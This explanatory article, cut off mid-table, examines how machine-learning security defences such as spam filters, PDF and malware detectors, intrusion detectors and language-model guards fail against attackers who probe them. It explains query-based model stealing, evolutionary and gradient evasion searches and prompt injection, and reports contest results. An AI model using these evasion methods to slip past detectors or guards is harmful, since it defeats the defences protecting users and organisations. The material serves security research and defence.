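# How AI-based cyber defences hold up against repeated attack attempts

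## What is an AI-based cyber defence, and what is probing?

An AI-based cyber defence uses a trained model to decide whether to block, flag or refuse something, such as a file, a login, network traffic, an email or a request to a chatbot. Organisations use these models because there is far too much to check by hand, and because attackers vary their material faster than anyone can write rules for it. But an attacker can usually try something, see what happens, change it and try again.

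The most familiar of these defences is the detector, a model that labels files, traffic or messages as malicious or benign. Malware scanners, phishing filters and intrusion detection systems (which watch a network or computer for signs of a break-in) can all work this way. Google claims on its *Gmail* page that its AI-enhanced filtering blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. If both figures are right, up to about 10,000 unwanted messages a minute could still get through.

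A guard is a filter, prompt or training method meant to stop people from hijacking or misusing a system built on a language model, an AI that reads text and writes replies. For example, the developer of an assistant that summarises email might use a second model to screen each message before the assistant reads it, or train the assistant to ignore commands inside emails. Some guards consist only of wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it.

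AI tools also sort the alarms that other defences raise, a task called triage. Microsoft sells an agent that uses a language model to read the suspicious emails that employees report and classify each as a real threat or a false positive. Microsoft says that more than 90% of these reports are harmless in most organisations. The agent closes the reports it classifies as harmless without an analyst reviewing them, and its verdicts also feed a feature that investigates and responds automatically. An attacker who gets a phishing email past the agent therefore also avoids the human review that an employee's report would once have triggered.

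### Signatures and learned decisions

Older security products scan every file or packet for signatures, which are fixed patterns such as a sequence of bytes from a known virus. The result is a match or no match, and an analyst can see exactly which pattern matched. But nobody can write a signature for an attack that nobody has seen, and a small change to a known attack may be enough to avoid a match. A vendor can loosen the pattern to catch more variants, though *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) pointed out that this also raises the risk of false alarms.

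A learned detector learns patterns from data instead of relying on ones written by hand. Developers collect many examples, label them malicious or benign, and use a training procedure to adjust the model's internal numbers until its output separates the two groups. Some intrusion detectors learn only what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Both kinds can give sensible answers on inputs that don't exactly match anything in their training data, which a signature cannot do.

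Developers cannot directly read the rule the model learns. The model picks up whatever features happened to separate the training examples, and an attacker can easily change some of those features without changing what the attack does. Spammers have long exploited this. Google (2023) lists their techniques: homoglyphs (characters that look like ordinary letters but have a different code), invisible characters, and stuffing a message with innocent keywords. These changes give the classifier a quite different string of symbols, even though a person still reads the same message.

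In response, Google replaced the component that turns text into numbers for the Gmail classifier with one that better withstands such tricks. Google reported that the spam detection rate rose by 38% over the baseline while the false positive rate fell by 19.4%. But it measured these changes on the mail Gmail was receiving at the time, from senders who had prepared their tricks for the earlier filter, so we can't tell from them how well the new filter would do once spammers had time to study it.

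### Why a detector cannot simply flag more

A learned detector usually gives each input a numerical score for how malicious it looks, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A malicious input that scores below the threshold is a missed attack, and a harmless input that scores above it is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of all harmless inputs that trigger an alarm.

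Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless material. At the lowest threshold, the detector flags everything, so it misses no attacks but is useless. A better model, like Google's new text component, can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but with any given model the operator must accept more of one to get fewer of the other.

That trade-off is much worse than it looks because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems produce 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector would catch 99 attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless events, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, a single day's alarms would fill more than a hundred eight-hour shifts.

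The table keeps the traffic and the 99% detection rate and changes only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real attacks among the alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in 1999, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from an alarm to the probability of its cause. Write P(I) for the share of events that belong to an intrusion, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is then

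P(I) × D / [P(I) × D + (1 − P(I)) × F]

When P(I) is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless F is very small too. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion touches ten records, so P(I) is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Lowering the detection rate has a much smaller effect. If it falls from 100% to 70% while the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are still real.

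These inputs were assumptions for a site of a few dozen users, and Axelsson called them subjective, but the logic does not depend on them. He also expected the security officer to learn to ignore the alarms well before there were too many to manage. He noted that burglars have long exploited this effect by defeating ordinary electronic alarms during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms.

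NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly says that learned detectors in security need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. It adds that trying to meet these demands together leaves the models open to manipulation. An operator who wants usable alarms has to set the threshold high. Some malicious inputs will then score below it, and an attacker needs to find only one that still works as an attack.

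### Probing and the attacker who does it

Probing means sending a defence a series of inputs and using its answers to choose the next one. A query is one input together with its answer. The answer can be a message to the attacker or something the attacker observes, such as a test email reaching an inbox they own or a copied file still being on the disk a minute later.

The attacker is looking for a bypass, an input that does what the attacker wants and gets past the defence. Anyone can make a piece of malware look harmless by deleting most of it, but the result no longer runs, so it is not a bypass. NIST notes that attack methods developed on images often fail when researchers apply them to network traffic or program files, because they produce inputs that could not exist as working traffic or software. This gives malware scanners some protection that image classifiers lack.

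An adaptive attacker changes method to suit the particular defence. Probing is one way to do this, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can also adapt by studying it without querying the live system. Much published testing involves no adaptation. In a static test, the developer collects attacks that worked against earlier systems, replays them against the new defence and counts how many get through. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but a low count may mean only that the defence recognises the attacks in the collection. Nasr and colleagues criticise developers of guards for commonly testing them this way, or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the guard.

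How much an attacker can learn depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can see the inside of the model, including its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set by training. Attackers normally have this access to any model whose developer has published it for download. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers, which may include a score or just the verdict. A score is more useful because it shows whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker may also have partial access, for instance knowing the architecture but not the parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and treats white-box attacks chiefly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

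People often confuse two kinds of attack on language-model systems, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do something its developer forbids, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, to redirect it, and the victim is usually an innocent user. For example, the email assistant described earlier might open a message containing a hidden command to forward private files to a stranger. NIST attributes this weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so they cannot reliably tell the user's request from a sentence in an email. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

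The difference also affects probing. Someone attempting a jailbreak sees the model's reply at once and can rephrase. An attacker who plants an injection in another person's email may never see the reply, so they have to watch for an effect, such as the stolen files arriving, or practise on their own account with the same product.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have doubted since the nineteenth century that a developer can avoid much of this by keeping the defence secret. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant the secrecy of the tables, code books and devices, not of the key, which the correspondents keep to themselves. He reasoned that if many people in an army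 carry the system, the enemy may capture it in any engagement in which one of them takes part.

Kerckhoffs's principle, in its general form, is that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design. The case for applying it to AI-based defences is similar to his own, since a vendor installs the same detector at thousands of customers and an attacker can become one of them. Nasr and colleagues adopt the principle and assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours offers far less protection than a good cipher, which no existing amount of computing can break.

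The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a typical learned detector has nothing that corresponds to a cipher's key. A cipher concentrates its secret in the key, and Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that the correspondents could change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the principle often forget this part. In a detector, the trained model and its threshold determine which inputs are flagged, and replacing the model means training and testing another one. NIST also observes that no strict mathematical proofs of security exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers adopt protective measures because they appear to work.

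Secrecy still slows attackers down, and for many purposes that delay may be enough. But although finding a bypass may take a long time, an attacker who has found one can then reuse it against every customer running the same model, until the vendor changes the model. Kerckhoffs made a similar point about ciphers. Officers of his day argued that a cipher that took three or four hours to break would do, because orders in the field went stale within hours. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that once the enemy had broken one message, they could immediately read every later message in the same key.

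Nasr and colleagues followed this principle and got past all twelve published guards they tried. Attack success rates against most of these guards had previously been reported as near zero. This result is limited evidence for the broader claim that most AI-based defences fail when an attacker can keep trying and learning. Twelve guards for language models are a narrow sample of what companies now deploy, and malware scanners and intrusion detectors work under different constraints.

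## How does an attacker learn from a defence's answers?

An attacker probes a defence by repeating a loop in which they try an input, observe the answer, score how close the attempt came to working, and use that score to choose the next input. Nasr and colleagues find that most adaptive attacks on language models follow this loop, whether a program or a person runs it.

Attackers gain much less from trying many inputs if they cannot tell which ones came close. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, call padding spam with innocent words a good word attack. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports on their tests against a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message. Adding random words did not get spam through and made the filter more accurate. Adding words typical of legitimate mail worked, and two attacks in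 which the spammer got feedback from the filter were very effective.

### A filter with 20 features

Suppose a spam filter checks 20 yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it contains a link. Each feature has a weight. The filter starts from a fixed number, adds the weights of the features that are present, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. This is called a linear detector.

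Twenty on/off features give 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. If only one got past the defence, an attacker trying them at random might have to test nearly all of them. Usually many get past, so the search would end sooner, but the attacker would have learned little to help with the next message.

Now suppose the filter returns its total. The attacker sends a message with none of the features and gets back the starting number, say −2.0. They then send a message whose only feature is a link. If the total is −0.5, the link has a weight of 1.5. After 19 more messages, one for each remaining feature, the attacker knows every weight. They have used 21 queries and can now work out, without sending any more, which changes would bring a message's total below zero.

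Many models return a probability instead of a total, but this makes little difference. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied logistic regression, a common linear model that turns the total into a probability p. The attacker can reverse that step:

w · x + b = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here x is the list of features in the query, w is the list of weights and b is the starting number. Each answer gives one linear equation in w and b. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, as long as no query is a combination of the others. The attacker can choose them all in advance and send them in one batch. Tramèr and colleagues copied a series of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input.

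### When the attacker sees only allow or block

An attacker who sees only the verdict can still find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. For a feature that can have any value in a range, such as the proportion of a message in capital letters, the attacker first needs one value that the filter blocks and one that it allows. They try the midpoint, keep the half in which the verdict changes, and repeat. Ten queries cut the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. At that rate, measuring 20 such features would take about 200 queries instead of 21.

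Tramèr and colleagues compared the two situations on several kinds of model. The table shows the average number of queries and how often the copy's answers matched the original's.

| Model copied | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (full agreement) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (full agreement) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
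| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (98–99%) |

Hiding the scores thus meant that copying took 20 to 100 times as many queries, but did not prevent it. Rounding the scores helped less. Scores rounded to four or five decimal places were as useful to the attacker as exact ones, and even scores rounded to two were much more useful than labels alone. This is to be expected, because an allow-or-block answer carries at most one bit of information and a score with two decimals can carry more than six.

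An attacker who gets no direct answer has to rely on side effects. The website 150sec describes early attacks on spam filters as largely blind, because spammers had no reliable sign of which tactics worked. A spammer can send test emails to their own inbox, or add a tracking pixel, a tiny image that loads from the spammer's server when somebody opens the message. If the image loads, the message probably reached a reader, but if it doesn't, the filter may have blocked the message or the recipient may have ignored it.

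An attacker can also learn from delays. If a mail system sends doubtful attachments for a slower second inspection, a message that arrives two minutes late probably came close to the threshold, which a plain "allow" would not have shown. But the server may have been busy, so the attacker has to repeat the test. If each test is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, the majority result of three tests is right about 97% of the time, but this takes three times as many queries.

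### How much the attacker needs to know

Early theory assumed that the attacker knew far more than this. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer in which the spammer knew every parameter of the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called this assumption unrealistic and instead had the attacker learn by querying the filter. This attacker knows which features the filter uses, has one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and can submit any other message to see whether the filter blocks it.

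They also defined success in a way that suits a spammer. The spammer has an ideal message, the one that sells best, and every change to it has a cost. If xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ the cost of changing feature i, then the cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The spammer wants the lowest-cost message that the filter allows, or one that costs at most k times as much. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the spammer can always find such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A polynomial such as n² grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, the number of combinations of n on/off features. The definition does not require the spammer to reconstruct the filter.

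Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear filters with continuous features, line searches like the one above can bring the spammer as close as desired to the best message, from the spammer's point of view, that gets past the filter. On/off features, like those of the 20-feature filter, have no midpoint to try. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, even determining whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

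The spammer can get a bypass anyway. They start from the legitimate message, which the filter allows, and undo its differences from the ideal spam one at a time, keeping each step that the filter still allows. They also try replacing any two differences with a single new one, and stop when neither kind of step works. If every difference matters equally to the spammer, the final message has at most twice as many differences as the best possible message. If an allowed message had fewer than half as many, its most useful difference would do more to get past the filter than the two least useful differences in the final message combined, so the spammer would already have made that swap.

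Lowd and Meek tested this on filters they had trained with 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or remove ordinary English words but could not use most of the filters' 290,000 features. Over half the time, the procedure found a message that needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible. With a 23,000-word dictionary, it took a median of 261,000 queries against a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against another linear filter. With only 1,000 words, the medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000.

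These figures leave out the 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other in which the spammer never found a single word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought that starting from a different pair of messages would probably solve this. They had also designed the procedure to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, and said that a spammer who knew the field could manage with far fewer. However, their filters stayed the same throughout, and they left open whether what a spammer learned would help against a retrained filter.

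*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extended the result from linear filters to detectors for which either the allowed or the blocked inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. An attacker can find a bypass that changes their input only slightly, using a polynomial number of queries and without reconstructing the boundary. Real neural networks can have much more complicated boundaries, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

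### Four ways to choose the next input

Attack methods differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Nasr and colleagues sort them into four families.

**Gradient methods** use the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would move the score fastest in the attacker's favour. An attacker with white-box access can compute it directly, but one who sees only scores has to estimate it. Changing each number in the input slightly to see how the score moves could take millions of queries for images. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) compared the scores of two versions of the image, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted. They averaged over many such pairs to get a rough gradient, took a small step in that direction and repeated the process.

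They used this to make image classifiers assign a randomly chosen wrong label to a slightly altered picture. Against a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they succeeded 99.2% of the time, using 24,780 queries on average. For the smaller images of CIFAR-10, the average was 4,910. The attack evidently needed only a rough direction, since each image in the ImageNet test consists of about 268,000 numbers and the attack averaged fewer than one query for every ten of them.

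Ilyas and colleagues also attacked systems that return scores only for the few most likely labels. They started with a picture that already had the label they wanted and gradually changed it into the picture they meant to disguise, keeping the wanted label among those returned. They used this method to fool Google's commercial image-recognition service, which returned at most ten labels.

Gradients work less well on text, because an attacker can't change a word by 1% and a small change of wording can greatly alter a language model's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They still consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

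**Search methods** need no gradient. In an evolutionary search, the attacker makes many variants of an input, keeps those that score best, then alters or combines them to make the next generation. A tree search builds on promising variants and abandons unpromising branches. Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the alterations, so that the variants were still sensible text.

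**Reinforcement learning** trains a model to attack. The model proposes inputs and is rewarded according to how the target responds, and training adjusts its parameters so that it proposes more inputs like the successful ones. An evolutionary search carries over only its best inputs from round to round, while reinforcement learning also changes the model that writes them, so some of what the model learns on one target may help with another.

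**Human trial and error** follows the same loop, but a person's judgement replaces the score. Even a refusal can help, because its wording may suggest what triggered the guard. Simple programs have long been much better than people at attacking image classifiers, but according to Nasr and colleagues, people have mostly done better against language models. The researchers therefore also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

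### Practising on a copy

An attacker can also use the answers to build a substitute model, a local copy of the defence to practise on. They send inputs, record the verdicts, and train their own model to give the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues got the best results on most models by working in rounds. After each round, they queried the inputs the copy was least certain about, because these lie near its decision boundary, and trained it again. They copied linear models this way from labels alone, with 827 queries. For neural networks, choosing queries this way worked little better than choosing them at random.

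The researchers also copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, two companies that ran machine-learning models for customers. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, on their own accounts, and the models were simple by today's standards.

Once the attacker has a copy, they have white-box access to it, so they can compute exact gradients and test as many inputs as they like. The defender sees none of this and cannot penalise the failures. Only the finished input goes to the real system. The copy doesn't have to be very good. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which copies that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time still produced inputs that usually fooled it.

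An input that fools a copy of the defence usually fools the original too, but not always. Ilyas and colleagues avoided copies for this reason, and because training one also takes queries. Both theory and practice suggest that copying a model is harder than getting one input past it, so a copy makes most sense for an attacker who plans many attacks on the same defence.

### When the altered input must still work

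Much of this research used images, where the attacker can change every pixel independently. Attackers have far less freedom to change programs and network traffic, which must keep working. For example, an intruder can pad packets or slow down a scan, but the packets must still follow the protocol and the scan must still reach its targets.

Extra requirements can greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needs, even for images. When Ilyas and colleagues wanted their altered pictures to keep fooling the classifier after rotations of up to 30 degrees, the average rose to 3.78 million queries, about 150 times as many as before, even though they allowed larger changes to the picture. They tested this on only ten images.

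*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on altered malware and similar objects. A program must be able to make the changes automatically. The altered object must still do what the original did and look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

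These constraints make it hard to turn a list of desired features back into a working program. Suppose an attacker knows that calling a certain system function would make an app look harmless. The call needs valid parameters and supporting code, which add other features, and some of those may make the app look more malicious. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions side-effect features. If x is the original set of features and δ is the intended change, the attacker ends up with x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. For ordinary changes to image pixels, η is zero, but for software the attacker generally can't calculate it in advance and has to build the altered program to find out.

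This adds a step to the probing loop, because the attacker must check whether each variant still works, not just whether it gets through. Pierazzi and colleagues summarise an earlier attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. It used an evolutionary search and ran the variants in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to confirm that the malicious network activity was still there.

The constraints slow attackers down but do not necessarily stop them. Pierazzi and colleagues wrote a program that inserted inactive pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones until DREBIN, a linear malware detector, classified the result as harmless. Every app the program managed to alter got past the detector, and altering an app took a few minutes on average. The researchers excluded apps on which their software crashed, and they checked only that altered apps would install and start. They also gave the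 attacker full knowledge of the detector, so the test does not measure how many queries an outsider would need.

The researchers repeated the test on a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker did have to change more features, but again every altered app got through. Before any alterations, the hardened version caught 69% of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while the ordinary version caught 90%.

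## How do malware and intrusion detectors fare when probed?

In researchers' public tests of malware detectors, skilled attackers got most of their files past the detectors, and in some tests every file. Nearly all of these detectors were static, meaning they judged a file by its contents without running it. Most of the tests date from 2016 to 2022, so they are a better guide to how such detectors fail than to how well today's products work.

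### Two PDF scanners

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files. PDFrate measures features such as file size and the number of fonts, then runs them through many decision trees. Its score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious. Hidost checks which of 6,087 kinds of internal object the file contains and where they appear in its structure. Its developers designed it to resist evasion, and reported that the strongest imitation attack they could conceive raised the number of malicious files it missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

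Xu and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who can submit any number of files and gets a score for each. They began with 500 malicious PDFs that both detectors caught. For each one, a program made 48 variants by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, taking the new objects from three harmless PDFs. It sent every variant to the detector for a score and opened it in a sandbox to check that it still made the same network requests as the original. Variants that no longer worked got the lowest possible score, so the search dropped them. The program then built the next generation from the best variants, for up to 20 generations.

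The program found a working bypass for all 500 files against both detectors. On one desktop computer, this took just under six days for PDFrate (roughly 16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost (roughly 5 minutes per file). Sandbox testing took up most of that time, at about 1,000 variants an hour. This implies an average of fewer than 300 variants per file for PDFrate and about 100 for Hidost, far fewer than the tens of thousands of queries that Lowd and Meek's procedure needed for spam.

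The search was this quick because both detectors relied on features that had little to do with the attack. PDFrate gave one malicious file a score of 0.998, close to the maximum. After the program added some ordinary pages, raising the number of fonts from 0 to 70, the score fell to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. People who write PDF malware rarely include any text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious. That was accurate for the training data, but an attacker can add a page of text in seconds. Inserting a single page object got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. Hidost had a similar weakness involving metadata, which ordinary PDF software adds automatically and hand-made malware usually lacks.

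The program also saved the sequences of changes that had worked and tried them first on later files. One sequence got 334 of the files past Hidost. Some variants also worked on a detector that the program had not queried. For 388 of the 500 files, the variants that got past Hidost also got past PDFrate. Variants that got past PDFrate also got past Hidost for only two files, because adding pages and fonts barely affects the structural features that Hidost uses. Hidost therefore held up better against variants made for the other detector, but an attacker who queried it directly beat it in a third of the time needed to beat PDFrate. Hidost was also the weaker detector before any files were altered, catching only 502 of 1,384 working malicious files, while PDFrate caught 1,378.

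The test conditions favoured the attacker, because both detectors ran on the researchers' own computer, nobody monitored the queries, and the models never changed. The researchers tested a copy of PDFrate that others had built from its documentation. Xu and colleagues expected their search to become much harder, and perhaps infeasible, if the detector hid its scores. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) tested this on the same two detectors with the same 500 files. Its attack derived its own measure of progress from the limited answers available, again found a bypass for every file, and outperformed earlier attacks that had used scores.

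### Windows programs and a commercial product

Program files are harder to alter than PDFs because a small mistake can stop them from running. In *Bot vs. Bot*, Anderson (2017) applied reinforcement learning to this problem, targeting a static detector trained on millions of samples. In his illustration, a few structural changes lower a program's score from 0.95 to 0.49, just inside the benign range, without affecting its behaviour. The approach has since become much stronger. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 78.8% against seven Android malware detectors that revealed only their verdicts.

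All of those detectors were research models. In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, published a bypass of CylancePROTECT, a commercial product that used a neural network to classify program files. They found it by reverse-engineering the product to learn which features it used, not by submitting thousands of variants. The product strongly favoured files resembling one video game. When the researchers appended text from that game to a malicious program, the product usually classified it as harmless.

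In its own account, carried by the AI Incident Database, Skylight claims its bypass worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability notice sponsored by the US government's cyber agency, puts the reported rate at about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50%. Cylance also disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal", according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game*. But even at 50%, an attacker with two or three malicious programs would probably get one through.

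One of the researchers told SearchSecurity (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*) that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week. Unlike the PDF attack, which needed a new search for each file, this bypass had to be worked out only once. Anyone could then apply it to any program without understanding the product or querying it.

Cylance sent customers an automatic patch three days after Skylight published. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this view on neural networks for images, not on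 a test of the patched product, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. The PDF experiments three years earlier had provided such evidence, and they support the center's pessimism.

### Four years of public contests

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which ran from 2019 to 2022, gave contestants malicious files to alter. To score, an altered file had to get past a detector and still work when the organisers ran it in a sandbox.

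Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes a 2019 white-box contest to alter 50 malicious programs so that they got past three models, for a maximum score of 150. The models' code and parameters were public. MRG Effitas, which built the contest platform, reports in *Machine learning evasion contest* that about 70 people registered and 11 got at least one file past at least one model. Two contestants reached the full 150 within hours of each other.

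The 2020 contest was closer to a real attack, since contestants could see inside only one of the three models. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that five of about 60 registrants beat at least one model with malware that still worked. Contestants used 5,654 scans in total. Two Brazilian researchers achieved the maximum score, but one of the hidden models was their own, an advantage outsiders would not have. The organisers broke ties in favour of whoever used the fewest scans, and noticed that contestants became slower and more cautious about submitting files.

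That contest also showed why it is important to check that altered malware still works. During the last five days, a fault in the platform let it accept files that crashed. Another contestant appeared to have won, and the organisers noticed the fault only after they had closed the contest and congratulated him.

Detectors did best in 2021. Contestants submitted six malware detectors that met the organisers' requirement of a false alarm rate below 1%. For the first time, nobody got every file past every model. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) states that the best models let through less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade them.

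Yet the leading contestants each got between 25 and 32 files past all six models. This is consistent with the 0.2% rate, since 0.2% of 90,000 submissions is 180, enough for several contestants to succeed with dozens of files each. Nearly all the failures must have come from people or programs submitting large numbers of poor variants. The winners used 600 scans across the six models and achieved 196 evasions, or about one for every three scans. A company that saw only the 0.2% would badly underestimate what those contestants could do to it. The leading contestants again included people who had submitted detectors of their own, so they knew more than most attackers about the kind of model they were trying to evade.

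Phishing detectors did much worse that year. Contestants had to alter the code of fake login pages to get them past the detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Four contestants achieved perfect scores, and most needed only five to eight queries for each success. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) gives one result in which 320 queries got ten pages past all seven models, fewer than five for each combination of page and model. Web pages are easy to disguise because the same visible page can be coded in countless ways.

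Many of the successful pages had encoded their real content, which the browser decoded when it displayed the page. CUJO AI had trained its models only on the raw files, where this content was unreadable. For 2022, it interpreted each page as a browser would and trained some of the models on the result. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the earlier attempts then stopped working. The organisers also dropped the malware track and removed all query limits. Contestants sent the phishing detectors 78,214 requests, but the winner did not send the most.

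### What happened with other antivirus engines

The contests mostly tested single models, but the organisers also checked how well commercial scanners detected the altered files. In 2020, CUJO AI uploaded ten of the original malicious programs to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. On average, 79% of engines flagged the originals and 62% flagged the winners' versions, which had evaded all three contest models.

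CUJO AI then tried two crude changes that involved no probing. Adding sections of meaningless data lowered the average to 65%, and packing the programs with an ordinary archiving tool lowered it to 53%. So the winners' bypass, which they had carefully tuned to three models, carried over only partly to other engines, where it did slightly better than the meaningless data and worse than the archiving tool. But ten files is a very small sample, and CUJO AI warns that comparing products through VirusTotal has known limitations.

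MRG Effitas saw something similar in 2019. Many contestants fooled some of the learned models by attaching extra data to the end of a program. Traditional signature scanning still caught most of these files because they still contained the malicious code that the signatures matched. Signatures can be evaded too, and the most common way is still packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs.

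Learned static detectors struggle with packing too. Most cannot read the contents of a packed file, so they have to classify it by the packing itself. Some treat packing as suspicious, and MRG Effitas found that at least one learned detector flagged the Windows calculator just because it was packed. A vendor whose customers use legitimate packed software has to limit such false positives, which means letting some packed files through.

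### Network intrusion detectors

Network detectors are also harder to probe because their alarms go to the defender, not the intruder. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, tried to get around this by using side effects instead of verdicts. They targeted a detector they had trained themselves on a public collection of more than 16 million simulated connections. They made slight random changes to network traffic and recorded the system's reactions, including response time, processor load, memory use and lost packets. They then used statistical tests to link these reactions to four properties of the traffic, which the final attack altered: the duration of a connection, its total number of packets, and the number of packets and bytes per second.

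After the attack, the detector caught 44% of malicious connections, down from 97%, and its overall accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%. About half of the alarms it still raised were false. Ennaji and colleagues also trained a second detector to look for abnormal traffic, but it recognised only 16% of the altered connections.

A real intruder might not do this well, for three reasons. An outsider can measure delays but can't normally read the processor load or memory use of the defender's machine, so this attacker had more access than the term "black-box" suggests. The published procedure also appears to alter every connection in the data, which may include harmless ones. A real intruder can alter only their own traffic, so some of the lost accuracy may come from changes they couldn't make. Finally, the researchers kept their changes small so that the traffic would still look realistic, but that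 doesn't ensure that the attack still works. For example, a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server may fail if the attacker has to slow it down.

Ennaji and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier work. They reviewed 17 studies of attacks on network detectors and judged that only six respected the links between features, such as the fact that sending more packets also changes the number of bytes. The attack in one of those six changed only the gaps between packets, and it sometimes escaped detection completely. High success rates from the other eleven deserve much less trust than the PDF results, because the PDF researchers ran each variant to confirm that it still worked.

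### Why the success rates differ so widely

The table sets out the main tests whose numbers of queries or scans are known or can be estimated, together with the Cylance bypass.

| Test | Target | What the attacker could see | Queries | Result | Check that it still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2016 | Two PDF detectors | Scores | Roughly 100 to 300 per file | All 500 files got past each detector | Sandbox |
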